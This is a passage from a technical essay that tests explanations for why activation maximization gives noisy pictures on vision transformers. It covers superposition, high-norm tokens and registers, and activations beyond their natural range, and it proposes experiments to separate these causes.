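Ghiasi and colleagues got noise from a ViT's keys, queries and values but readable pictures from its feed-forward layers. They suspect that the keys, queries and values pack too many features into too few dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If newer models rely on superposition more than GoogLeNet did, that could explain why activation maximization fails on them.

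### Features that share dimensions

A feature here is a property of the image that the network represents, such as fur or a wheel. Suppose that feature i has its own direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, and that a layer's activations are roughly the sum

h = Σ aᵢ vᵢ

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than d features has to let some of them overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains why this can work: most features are absent from most images, so the overlapping ones rarely get in each other's way.

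Superposition can spoil a feature visualization in two ways, the simpler being that one neuron may respond to several features. A neuron is one entry of h, and if the directions for cats, foxes and cars all have a large value in that entry, the neuron responds to all three, like the one Olah and colleagues found in GoogLeNet. No single image is then the best picture of what the neuron detects. Depending on the random start, the optimizer may produce a cat, a car, or an image filled with pieces of both. This would explain a confusing collage, but not obviously fine-grained noise.

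The other problem is interference, which affects even a target that matches one feature exactly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the response along direction vⱼ as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature itself. The second comes from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ. An optimizer can raise the response by increasing either term.

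### Why interference hurts an optimizer more

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose a photograph contains a unit's target feature and 60 others, all at strength 1. The contributions of the other 60 partly cancel and typically total √60 × 0.036, or about 0.28, compared with 1 from the target feature. A network can remove most of this interference by learning a negative bias that makes the unit ignore anything below, say, 0.5.

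An optimizer can select the features that increase the response. Among 10,000 features, about 5,000 overlap positively with the target, by 0.0288 on average. If the optimizer could switch on all of them at strength 1, they would add about 144 to the response, compared with 1 from the target. It would need only 18 of them to pass a threshold of 0.5.

No real image could contain thousands of unrelated features at full strength, so 144 is an extreme case. A single gradient step gives a more modest estimate. If every feature is equally easy to add to the image, the gradient adds each one in proportion to its overlap with the target. The target feature gets 1 and feature i gets vⱼ · vᵢ, which raises the response by (vⱼ · vᵢ)². With M features in d dimensions, the others together raise the response by about

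M/d = 10,000/768 ≈ 13

times as much as the target feature does. Half of this comes from weakening features with a negative overlap. If those features are already absent, the ratio is about 6.5, which still leaves most of the gain to features other than the target. The ratio depends on the number of features per dimension, so a large model with many features is no worse off than a small one if its layers are wider in proportion.

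Small networks behave much like this. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to identify one of k classes after squeezing the input through m dimensions, and calculated which small change to the input should mislead each network most. Gradient steps found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. (A value of 1 means the same direction, and random changes scored 0.) *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper makes only tentative claims about how far this applies to real models. Both results concern small changes to an input, but activation maximization follows the same kind of gradient for much longer.

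The figure of 60 active features is probably too low for a ViT. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) reports 300 to 700 active features per patch token in CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 20 to 50 in the language model GPT-2. If these features all had strength 1 and random directions, they would produce interference of 0.6 to 1.0 on ordinary photographs, nearly as much as the target itself. CLIP works well on photographs, so presumably either most of these features are weak or training has kept the ones that often occur together from overlapping much.

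Layer normalization also limits how much the optimizer can increase the response, because the response then depends only on the angle between the token's vector and vⱼ. The cosine of that angle is about 1/√61, or 0.13, when the target feature and 60 others are active, and about 0.9 when the target and all 5,000 helpful features are active. The response would grow about sevenfold instead of 144-fold, but the image would still consist almost entirely of features other than the target.

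### Feed-forward units, keys, queries and values

In ViT-B/16, a query has 768 entries and the expanded feed-forward layer has 3,072 units. If each had to represent the same 10,000 features, the query would have about 13 features per entry and the feed-forward layer about 3.3 per unit. This fits the results of Ghiasi and colleagues, who propose that the network uses the wider layer to store features that are "relatively disentangled".

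Their objective was the sum of one entry over all patches, minus a total variation penalty with a weight of 0.00005. At each of 400 Adam steps, they computed the gradient from eight altered copies of the image. They shifted each copy by up to 32 pixels in both directions, multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.37 and 2.7, and moved its values up or down by up to 1. They also added Gaussian noise. Over the run, the noise's standard deviation fell from 0.5 to 0 and the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.

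They applied this to the feed-forward layers of 38 models, including DeiT, CoaT, ConViT, PiT, Swin and Twins, all variants of the ViT. They checked the pictures against the photographs that activated each unit most. For example, a picture from the fifth layer of ViT-B/16 looked like gravel. The matching photograph showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit responded to the patches of gravel but not the lizard. They present many such examples but no scores, so the success rate is unknown.

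When they targeted the input of the attention layers, which also has 768 entries, only the pictures from early layers were roughly meaningful. They suggest this is because early layers have fewer features to store. But they didn't count the features in any layer or vary a layer's width while keeping everything else the same, so entanglement remains a hypothesis.

The layers also differ in ways unrelated to the number of features. A feed-forward unit passes through GELU, a function that keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones. GELU acts on each entry separately, which favors matching single entries to single features during training. Keys and queries affect the model only through their dot products, so rotating all the keys and queries of an attention head together would change every entry but not the head's output. The entries of values are similarly arbitrary, because the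 model only averages the values and multiplies them by another matrix. A single entry of a key, query or value may therefore have no particular meaning, even if the layer stores few features.

The objective itself is poorly suited to keys. Adding the same vector to the key of every patch shifts all the attention scores of a given query by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. When an optimizer raises one key entry across all patches, part of the increase therefore has no effect on the attention weights.

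The difference in width may also matter less than it seems. The model computes feed-forward units and query entries in the same way, each as a weighted sum of the normalized token's 768 numbers plus a bias. Feed-forward units then pass through GELU, but where a unit is active, increasing GELU's output means increasing this weighted sum. The same interference therefore affects the optimization in both cases. If feed-forward units give better pictures, it is probably because their weights point along more meaningful directions.

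DeiT-tiny is one of the 38 models that Ghiasi and colleagues use to validate their method. Its tokens have only 192 numbers each, so its expanded feed-forward layer has 768 units, the same width as the keys in ViT-B/16. A width of 768 alone evidently doesn't make the method fail, although such a small model may also store fewer features.

To separate the effect of width from that of alignment, one could maximize random mixtures of ViT-B/16's 3,072 feed-forward units instead of single units. The layer would be just as wide, but the targets would no longer line up with its units. If the mixtures gave noise, width couldn't explain why feed-forward pictures are readable.

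Even the images of feed-forward units may depend heavily on the added noise. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) report that the images become unintelligible again when the noise is reduced or removed. They consider the method close to a random search and decided not to use it. That comparison seems a little harsh, since the optimizer still follows a gradient, averaged over noisy copies, and the noise is gone by the end of the run. But if feed-forward units also depend this much on noise, having more room for features isn't enough to make them easy to visualize.

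### Does superposition grow with size?

A larger model could have less superposition, because it has more units to divide its features among. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this a reason to expect larger models to be easier to understand, and tested 767 units in nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more.

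When the example images were photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, while ConvNeXt and the ViT were slightly harder. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference. When the examples were optimized pictures, participants did worse on all seven convolutional networks tested, and they tended to score lower on networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test optimized pictures from the ViTs.

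The photographs for a unit didn't become clearer or much more confusing in larger models, which suggests that these models neither spread their features out nor pack many more into each unit. The test is indirect, because people can learn to recognize a unit that responds to both cats and cars when the examples include both. It also covers a modest range of sizes. The two ViT-L models that Görgün and colleagues tested have over three times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B.

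The study also included a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Optimized pictures from the adversarially trained version were significantly more helpful, and beat those from every other network except GoogLeNet. With photographs, the differences between models were too small to matter in practice. Units that mix several features can't easily explain why the adversarially trained ResNet's units seem easier to understand from optimized pictures but not from photographs, though interference could explain it if adversarial training reduces the overlap between features.

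Zimmermann and colleagues also tried to account for units that respond to more than one feature. They generated several pictures per unit at once and added a term that rewards differences between them, so that a unit that responds to both cats and cars could produce a picture of each. For each unit, they made this term as strong as possible while still having the pictures activate the unit at least as much as any photograph did. The pictures were still less helpful than photographs.

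Some evidence suggests that larger ViTs contain mixed units. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) recorded 24,576 feed-forward outputs in CLIP ViT-L/14 while it processed 500 synthetic images of coloured shapes. One neuron in the sixteenth block responded to squares, circles and the colour pink. But each image contained up to five shapes, and the neuron might detect some property that squares and circles share. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes ViTs as more prone to mixed neurons than convolutional networks are, but it cites earlier work for this and doesn't measure it.

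None of these studies counts features per dimension as models grow, and doing so would be hard. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists a model's features, but the researcher decides how long the list is. For example, the SAEs for CLIP and DINO in *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) have 49,152 features for 768 dimensions because the researchers chose to make the dictionary 64 times as wide as the layer.

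### Maximizing a single feature

Maximizing an SAE feature instead of a neuron is a more direct test. If mixed units are the problem, the resulting pictures should be clearer.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters looking at photographs found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. They judged 640 examples per layer without knowing which were neurons and which were SAE features. Sixteen people from outside the field also found the SAE features easier to interpret. But some features in the middle layers represented things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, so an optimized image of one could be accurate and still be unrecognizable.

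Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) came closest to the test in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on the last layers of three models: DINOv2, SigLIP (an encoder trained on captions, like CLIP) and an ImageNet ViT, so that a feature had the same number in all three. They then optimized a separate image for each model to maximize the same feature. The published examples include curves, animal haunches and faces in a crowd.

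These pictures show that activation maximization can produce recognizable results from SAE features of large ViTs. But Thasarathan and colleagues used MACO and didn't make pictures of ordinary neurons with the same settings, so any improvement could come from MACO or from the choice of target. Zhou and colleagues also used MACO on single features, and their pictures often still contained noise. Comparing neurons and SAE features in one ViT, with the standard recipe and blind ratings, would show how much mixed units matter.

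Most work on SAEs in ViTs illustrates features with real images instead of optimized ones. *SALVE* (2025) marks the parts of photographs that matter to features of ViT-B/16, such as the building in a picture of a church. Joseph and colleagues illustrate the features of CLIP with the photographs that activate them most. Real images can mislead in a ViT because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) that the patch where a feature is active is often not the patch that caused the activity. One feature of CLIP seemed to detect an open mouth, but it also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face. An optimized image could in principle reveal such a requirement, so the lack of a good method for producing one matters more.

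SAE features also differ in clarity between models of similar size. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, who predicted where SAE features from six ViTs would be active in new images and described what the features represented. Features from DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were consistently harder to interpret than those from ImageNet classifiers of matching size. Training, rather than parameter count, seems to explain this difference.

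Maximizing an SAE feature wouldn't remove interference, however. The SAE computes a feature's strength as another weighted sum of the same 768 numbers, so the optimizer can still raise it by adding thousands of overlapping features. A noisy picture of an SAE feature would count against mixed units as the cause but not against interference. To test for interference, one could maximize one feature while penalizing the activity of all the others:

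L(x) = zⱼ(x) − μ Σ zᵢ(x), summed over all i other than j

Here zᵢ is the strength the SAE assigns to feature i, and μ sets the size of the penalty. If the noise consists of many unrelated features at low strength, this objective should remove it. The strengths would need to be nonnegative, because otherwise the optimizer could raise the objective by pushing the other features below zero. The objective will also penalize some useful features, since a picture of a wheel may need edges and curves.

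### The objection from class logits

Activation maximization also fails on logits, and mixed units can't explain this, because training gives each logit exactly one meaning.

Class directions can still overlap. A logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer, and Stevinson and colleagues note that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 logits from only 512 numbers, so the directions for different classes can't all be at right angles. But this limit doesn't apply to the networks that Görgün and colleagues tested. ResNet50 computes its logits from 2,048 numbers, and ConvNeXt-base, DenseNet121 and the two ViT-L models from 1,024. All five gave poor pictures even though they have enough dimensions for 1,000 directions at right angles.

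Class directions can overlap even when a network has enough dimensions to keep them separate. Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can cause this by making a classifier use fewer dimensions than it has. Similar classes also share directions because they share visible features. This may be why ResNet50 classified its own picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, though it doesn't explain the coral reef.

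The layers below the logits are in superposition, and the gradient passes through all of them on its way to the pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes how interference in one layer can activate unwanted features, which then become input to the next. By the last layer, many small errors could add up to a high logit for "Maltese dog" even if nothing in the image looks like one.

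But this reply applies equally to GoogLeNet, which has mixed neurons and more classes and features than any one of its layers could easily keep apart, yet still gave readable pictures. Superposition can explain why newer models fail only if their inner layers have more features per dimension than GoogLeNet's, or if something else about them makes interference easier to exploit. Without a measurement, one could blame any bad picture on superposition somewhere below the target.

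Stevinson and colleagues have already trained models that could be used to test whether superposition contributes to the failure. They built small 12-layer ViTs for several image datasets and forced the information for k classes through m dimensions just before the logits, with m/k set to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. They trained five copies of each version. One could run the same activation maximization procedure on all of them and compare the pictures. If the pictures got noisier as m/k fell, superposition would be enough to cause at least part of the failure. If they stayed the same, that would rule out overlap between classes as a cause, but not overlap in the earlier layers, because the bottleneck affects only the end of the network.

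## Do high-norm tokens disrupt the optimization?

In some ViTs, a few patch tokens, usually in plain background areas, have vectors about ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens seem to violate the assumption that no small group of patches dominates the computation.

### Which models have them

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found these tokens while investigating why DINOv2 did badly at locating objects without labels (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). At the output of the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens had a length below 100, but 2.37% had a length above 150. The longer tokens began to stand out around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of the six DINOv2 sizes tested, only the three largest had them. OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP) and DeiT-III (a ViT trained on labelled images) had them even at the smaller "Base"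 size, while the original DINO had none.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. They confirmed the result for the largest DINOv2 and found no high-norm tokens in DINOv2 Small or Base. But they also found the tokens in small versions of DeiT-III, and OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, so size alone evidently doesn't determine whether they appear.

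They also found that high attention and high norm don't always go together. In DINOv2-L, some patches received a lot of attention without having unusually high norms, so bright spots in an attention map don't prove that a model has high-norm tokens. In Swin, the high-norm tokens clustered over coherent parts of the image instead of isolated background patches.

### What the tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens of DINOv2. The models identified a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, compared with 22.8% from a high-norm token. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. But high-norm tokens were much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one high-norm token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. Darcet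 and colleagues concluded that the network discards the content of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

Baxevanakis and colleagues found that high-norm tokens had a similar advantage in ImageNet classification, about ten percentage points, in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. The loss of position information was less consistent across models. In the largest DINOv2, accuracy in predicting a token's exact position fell from 45.5% for ordinary tokens to 7.6% for high-norm ones. The two accuracies were nearly equal in DeiT3-M, and accuracy was slightly higher for high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B.

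In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpret these tokens differently. In the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, they found that fewer than four values per image were far larger than the rest. These values were in fixed dimensions of the token vector and stayed nearly the same from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP greatly reduced its accuracy, but replacing them with their averages hardly changed it. On this view, the tokens supply a constant offset that the attention layers depend on.

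Both interpretations could be partly right, because a token can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. If the network uses image information from these tokens, an optimizer can change a logit through them during activation maximization. If it uses only a constant from them, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) links high-norm tokens to texture, but its result probably describes ordinary tokens with slightly above-average norms. It is therefore weak evidence that high-norm tokens explain textured pictures. The paper studied DINOv2-Small, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm tokens, and selected the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms in layer 8.

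### Registers and register neurons

Darcet and colleagues added registers to free the patches from this role. Registers are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The network learns their starting values in training and discards the registers at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps, though most experiments used four. The long vectors then appeared only among the registers. Classification accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, and DINOv2's success at locating objects on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%.

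Sun and colleagues later replaced every register at every layer of DINOv2 with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, which supports their view that the network mainly needs the registers to supply constant values.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the high-norm tokens to a few feed-forward neurons in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, these tokens appeared after the feed-forward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches. To find such neurons automatically, they averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and kept the neurons with the highest averages, which they call register neurons.

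They could then choose where the high-norm tokens appeared. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. A high-norm token appeared at that patch, and they could arrange several in the shape of a heart. The same procedure with random neurons had little effect. When they moved the activations to an untrained extra token that started as a vector of zeros, the patches no longer had outliers and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet didn't fall. Switching the neurons off instead reduced it by about 20%.

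Register neurons are poor targets for activation maximization because they don't seem to detect any particular object or texture. But they are too rare to explain why the method fails on so many units. In CLIP ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues needed only 100 of about 100,000 neurons.

### Dominating a sum over patches

When the objective sums a unit's response over all patches, a few extreme tokens could outweigh the others. This is a real risk if the unit is an entry of the token vector itself. Sun and colleagues call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median. If three of 196 tokens have a massive value in that entry and the rest have the median value, those three supply about 94% of the sum.

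Feed-forward units are better protected from high-norm tokens because layer normalization comes first and gives every token the same norm, apart from the learned scale and offset. In a token with 768 entries and one massive value, the massive entry becomes about √768, or 28, and the others become nearly zero. A unit whose weights are all of similar size responds about as strongly to this token as to an ordinary one, in which 768 moderate contributions partly cancel. Only a unit with an unusually large weight on the massive entry would respond much more strongly.

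Massive values can also make up a large share of the sum but only a small share of the gradient. If they stay nearly constant as the image changes, they raise the objective but have little effect on how the optimizer changes the image.

When the objective is a logit, the high-norm tokens could instead dominate the class token's attention. Attention weights add up to 1, so if these tokens receive 80% of the weight, the ordinary patches share the remaining 20%, which would shrink their gradients through the value vectors. But Adam adjusts for the size of the gradient, so a steady reduction that affects all the ordinary patches equally matters little.

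If high-norm tokens dominated the optimization, the damage should be local. A few patch-sized squares would contain strong detail while the rest of the picture developed slowly, though jitter might blur the edges of these squares.

### Creating more high-norm tokens

An optimizer could also raise the objective by turning ordinary patches into high-norm ones. If the target entry takes massive values, each new high-norm token could add as much to the sum as hundreds of ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues' intervention shows that activating a few register neurons is enough to produce a high-norm token at almost any patch, so an image would only have to activate the same neurons.

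In photographs, high-norm tokens appear mostly where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. The optimizer might therefore produce plain areas, or an unnatural pattern that activates the register neurons more strongly. These artifacts could then spread from patch to patch until they covered the image, and images optimized for different units might look alike. The share of high-norm tokens should rise far above 2% during the run.

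This is the only one of the three routes that would easily spoil a whole image. It also depends most on the target, because the objective favors massive entries only if they increase the target unit's activation. Nobody appears to have counted high-norm tokens during activation maximization.

### Weakening the gradient through layer normalization

Layer normalization also affects the gradient on its way back to the pixels. Let s be the standard deviation of a token v, and n = (v − mean(v)) / s the normalized token. If g is the gradient with respect to n, the gradient with respect to v is

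(1/s) · [ g − mean(g) − n · mean(gᵢnᵢ) ]

where the last mean runs over the token's entries. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on the token's length, but the factor 1/s does. A token with ten times the spread therefore passes back about a tenth of the gradient.

Raising one entry to 276 in a token with 768 entries and a standard deviation of 1 makes the vector ten times as long and raises s to about 10. Layer normalization then shrinks the other entries to a tenth of their usual size, as Sun and colleagues also describe, and their gradients shrink by the same factor. For the massive entry, the term with n cancels most of the remaining gradient, leaving about a thousandth of the original. Once a massive value has formed, increasing it further therefore has almost no effect on the objective through layer normalization.

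The reduction requires the extra length to be nearly constant. If a token became ten times as long because every entry responded ten times as strongly to the pixels, the stronger response would cancel the effect of the extra length. Sun and colleagues found that the length comes from a few steady values, which suggests that this cancellation doesn't happen.

The reduction also doesn't compound across layers. Each block adds its output to the token, so the gradient has a direct path back that bypasses layer normalization. The gradient of a class logit reaches a patch token through the class token's attention to it, which includes one normalization of the patch token. From there, the gradient can follow the direct path without shrinking tenfold again at every block.

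How much this matters depends on whether the optimizer changes pixels or Fourier coefficients. In pixel space, Adam largely cancels a steady tenfold reduction in the gradient, so the pixels of the affected patch still change at nearly the normal speed. With Fourier parameterization, every wave spans the whole image, so the stronger gradients from other patches determine most of each step. The affected patches would then stay close to the starting noise or fill with whatever the waves add there. In photographs, such patches lie mostly in plain areas and near the border, so they would probably cause isolated gaps there rather than noise across the whole image.

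Indirect evidence suggests that a high-norm patch can lose its influence on the output. Jiang and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs with a misleading word written over an object, and it chose the class named by the word in 50.5% of cases. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text. If the output hardly depends on what a patch shows, the gradient at its pixels is probably weak. But their edit changed the computation in several layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of layer normalization.

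### Do the published failures fit?

All three routes require high-norm tokens to exist at or before the target's layer. In the models where researchers have located them, these tokens form well into the network, around layer 15 of 40 in the largest DINOv2 and at layer 6 of 12 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Ghiasi and colleagues found that optimizing images for keys, queries and values produced noise even in early layers of a ViT. If high-norm tokens form at a similar depth in that model, they can't have caused the noise in its early layers.

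The images that Ghiasi and colleagues produced for the input of the attention layers fit this hypothesis better, because only those from early layers were roughly meaningful. But superposition could also explain why quality declines with depth. A sudden drop in quality at the layer where the high-norm tokens form would be stronger evidence.

High-norm tokens also seem too few to explain how much of the image is damaged. At the 2.37% rate found in DINOv2, a ViT-B/16 would have about five of them among its 196 patches, but the noise and repeated motifs in published pictures cover much more of the image than that. Domination and weak gradients don't easily explain this, and the creation of new high-norm tokens would explain it only if their number grew enormously.

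It isn't clear whether the ViTs in the published failures have high-norm tokens. The four main studies of these tokens did not test the FlexiViT and standard ViT used by Fel and colleagues, or the two ViT-L classifiers used by Görgün and colleagues. The results for DeiT-III make it plausible that supervised classifiers like these have high-norm tokens, but the exceptions among DINOv2 models show that their presence can vary from model to model. Checking would take little more than running some photographs through each network and plotting the token norms.

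Activation maximization also fails on convolutional networks such as ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which have no tokens, attention or layer normalization. High-norm tokens could therefore at most add to the problem in ViTs.

Conversely, models from families with high-norm tokens can produce readable images. Fort and Whitaker got recognizable scenes from CLIP models, although nobody has reported whether those exact versions have such tokens. Comparing token norms in those models and in the CLIP models that gave bad images would be a simple way to look for a connection.

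Registers might not fix activation maximization even in models where high-norm tokens contribute to its failure. *DINOv3* (2025) reports outliers in single feature dimensions as well as in patches, although the model has four registers. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ViTs on pure white noise, which is close to where activation maximization starts. The final-layer keys of DINOv2 and DINOv3 formed smooth or grid-like patterns across the patches, and much of this response was the same for every noise image. The response was strong even in DINOv2-Base, which doesn't have high-norm tokens, and in DINOv3, which has registers. A target that follows one of these patterns would reveal little about image content. Lin and colleagues trace the effect in the last layers to a training objective that predicts hidden patches, so it probably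 doesn't explain failures in ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

### Comparing models with and without registers

Nobody appears to have run activation maximization on matched models with and without registers, so the evidence for the proposed link comes from attention maps and the features of photographs. Registers do improve these. *DINO-QPM* (2026), for example, reports that they significantly improve an interpretable classifier built on DINOv2. But they may not make the gradients cleaner when an image is being optimized.

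Jiang and colleagues' untrained register allows the closest comparison because it leaves all the learned weights unchanged. The experiment would optimize images for units after the sixth layer of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, with and without the extra token, using the same random start and settings for each unit. Recording each patch token's norm and the gradient at its pixels during the run would also distinguish between the three routes. If the patch tokens no longer had high norms but the images remained just as noisy, high-norm tokens couldn't be the main cause in that model.

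The published DINOv2 models allow a second comparison, since each size is available with and without trained registers. The two versions were trained separately, so a given neuron may not have the same role in both, and class logits would be better targets. The Small and Base models could serve as controls because they have no high-norm tokens to remove. If registers improved their images as much as those from the larger models, the improvement would have to come from something other than removing those tokens.

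## Does the optimizer push activations beyond their natural range?

High-norm tokens can't explain why activation maximization fails on convolutional networks. Another hypothesis, which could apply to any network, is that the pictures go wrong because the optimizer pushes the target unit beyond its natural range, the span of values it takes on real images. The optimizer can keep raising the unit's response past the highest value that any photograph produces, and training never shaped the network's behaviour there.

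A simple model shows why that would matter. Suppose a unit's response to an image is the sum of real evidence for its feature, which varies between images with variance 1, and an independent error with variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the error accounts on average for σ²/(1 + σ²) of any unusually high response. That share is 8% when σ = 0.3, as training might achieve on photographs, and 90% when σ = 3, as might happen far from photographs. In the second case, a search for the highest response would mostly select for error.

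*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit on predicting a unit's responses from its extremes. If someone knows only which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are, any rule they use to predict its response to other images will be wrong by at least half the unit's range for some network with the same extremes. For example, one unit might stay near its minimum until an image is more than halfway to the best one, while another is already at its maximum by then. The proof covers the worst case and leaves open how often trained networks behave this way.

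The hypothesis can mean that the target unit's response is too high, or that the activations in earlier layers form combinations that no photograph produces, even when the target's response is ordinary. The evidence for these two versions is quite different.

### How much room does a vision transformer leave?

In a ViT, layer normalization limits the response. Before applying its learned scale and offset, it gives a token's 768 numbers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their squares then add up to 768, so the normalized vector n always has length √768, about 27.7.

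Suppose a unit computes w · n, where w is a weight vector of length 1 and n is a 768-dimensional vector with squared length 768. The response can't exceed the length of n, which is about 27.7. For a random direction w, the response is typically about 1 in size, because the squared length of n is spread over 768 dimensions. This limit would allow an optimizer to raise the response to more than 20 times its typical size.

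A higher response leaves less of the token's squared length for other features. If the response is r, the part of n at right angles to w has a squared length of 768 − r². A response of 5 leaves 97% of the total, a response of 20 leaves 48%, and a response of 27.7 leaves nothing. At 27.7, the token points exactly along w and contains no independent information about edges, background or the rest of the object. No photograph is likely to produce such a token, but an optimizer could approach it by combining many overlapping features.

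The bound limits how large the response can get, but the optimizer may not reach it in practice. The bound also doesn't explain why ViTs would fail more than convolutional networks. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 use batch normalization, which after training subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. This doesn't cap the response, so the optimizer can push it further in these networks than in ViTs.

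### Higher logits and worse pictures

Fel and colleagues measured how the logit changed as they removed parts of MACO and of Fourier parameterization on FlexiViT. In the table, each MACO row after the first has one more component removed. The last column is their plausibility score. Lower values are better for both this score and FID.

| Method | Logit | FID | Distance to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
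| Fourier, with random transformations | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673 |
| Fourier, without them | 12.4 | 312.5 | 736 |
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 211.0 | 572 |
| MACO, no transparency map | 5.05 | 208.1 | 618 |
| MACO, also no crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680 |
| MACO, also no added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707 |

Removing the random transformations almost quadrupled the Fourier logit and moved the pictures further from photographs by both measures. Removing MACO's crops and noise also raised its logit and moved its pictures further from photographs. Fel and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between a high logit and a plausible picture.

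The trade-off fits the hypothesis, but removing the transformations also lets the optimizer use patterns that work only at one exact alignment, and these could spoil the picture whether or not the logit is too high. Also, Fourier pictures with transformations have the lowest logit, but they are further from photographs than complete MACO pictures.

To tell whether any of these logits is outside the natural range, one needs the logits of real photographs, which the comparison doesn't include. A rough estimate is possible from the softmax. If the other 999 logits are all near 0, a logit S gives the class a probability of

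P = e^S / (e^S + 999)

A logit of 3.22 then corresponds to a probability of 2.4%, 5.12 to 14%, and 12.4 to 99.6%. A photograph that the network classified with 90% confidence would have a logit of about 9.1. On this estimate, the Fourier pictures made with transformations have lower logits than a clearly recognized photograph, although they look worse. The estimate assumes that the other logits are near 0, which may not be true in FlexiViT, so measuring the logits of a few thousand validation photographs would be much better.

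### Do inner units exceed their natural range?

For units inside a network, the findings conflict. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized pictures produced much higher activations in a ResNet-50 than photographs did, and they used this gap to build units that respond only to optimized pictures. But Görgün and colleagues found that Fourier and MACO pictures activated inner neurons of a ResNet-50 less, on average, than the photographs that activated those neurons most.

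The results may differ because Geirhos and colleagues used small shifts, rotations and changes of scale, while Görgün and colleagues optimized enlarged crops and then measured the response to the whole picture. An optimizer can evidently push activations beyond their natural range in ResNet-50, but it also produces poor pictures when activations fall short of that range.

The pictures that Zhou and colleagues made from DINOv3 with MACO come closest to a direct test. These pictures activated each feature only about as strongly as the photographs that activate it most, but they still often contained high-frequency artifacts. So activation maximization can fail without activating the target feature too strongly, at least in DINOv3.

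Adversarially trained networks offer some support for the hypothesis. In a robust ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized pictures and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation, and for some units a photograph gave a slightly higher response than the optimized picture. Optimized pictures from robust networks are also clearer. But adversarial training suppresses strong responses to small changes in the input, which could explain both the clearer pictures and the more similar ranges without one causing the other.

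### Comparing the paths through a network

A picture can give the target an ordinary response and still produce unusual activations in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and used the standard method to generate ten pictures for each class logit. In each layer, they compared the activations of these pictures with those of correctly classified photographs. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similar the ranking of a layer's units by activation is for two images.

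To put the result on a common scale, they calculated

s = (ρ_picture − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

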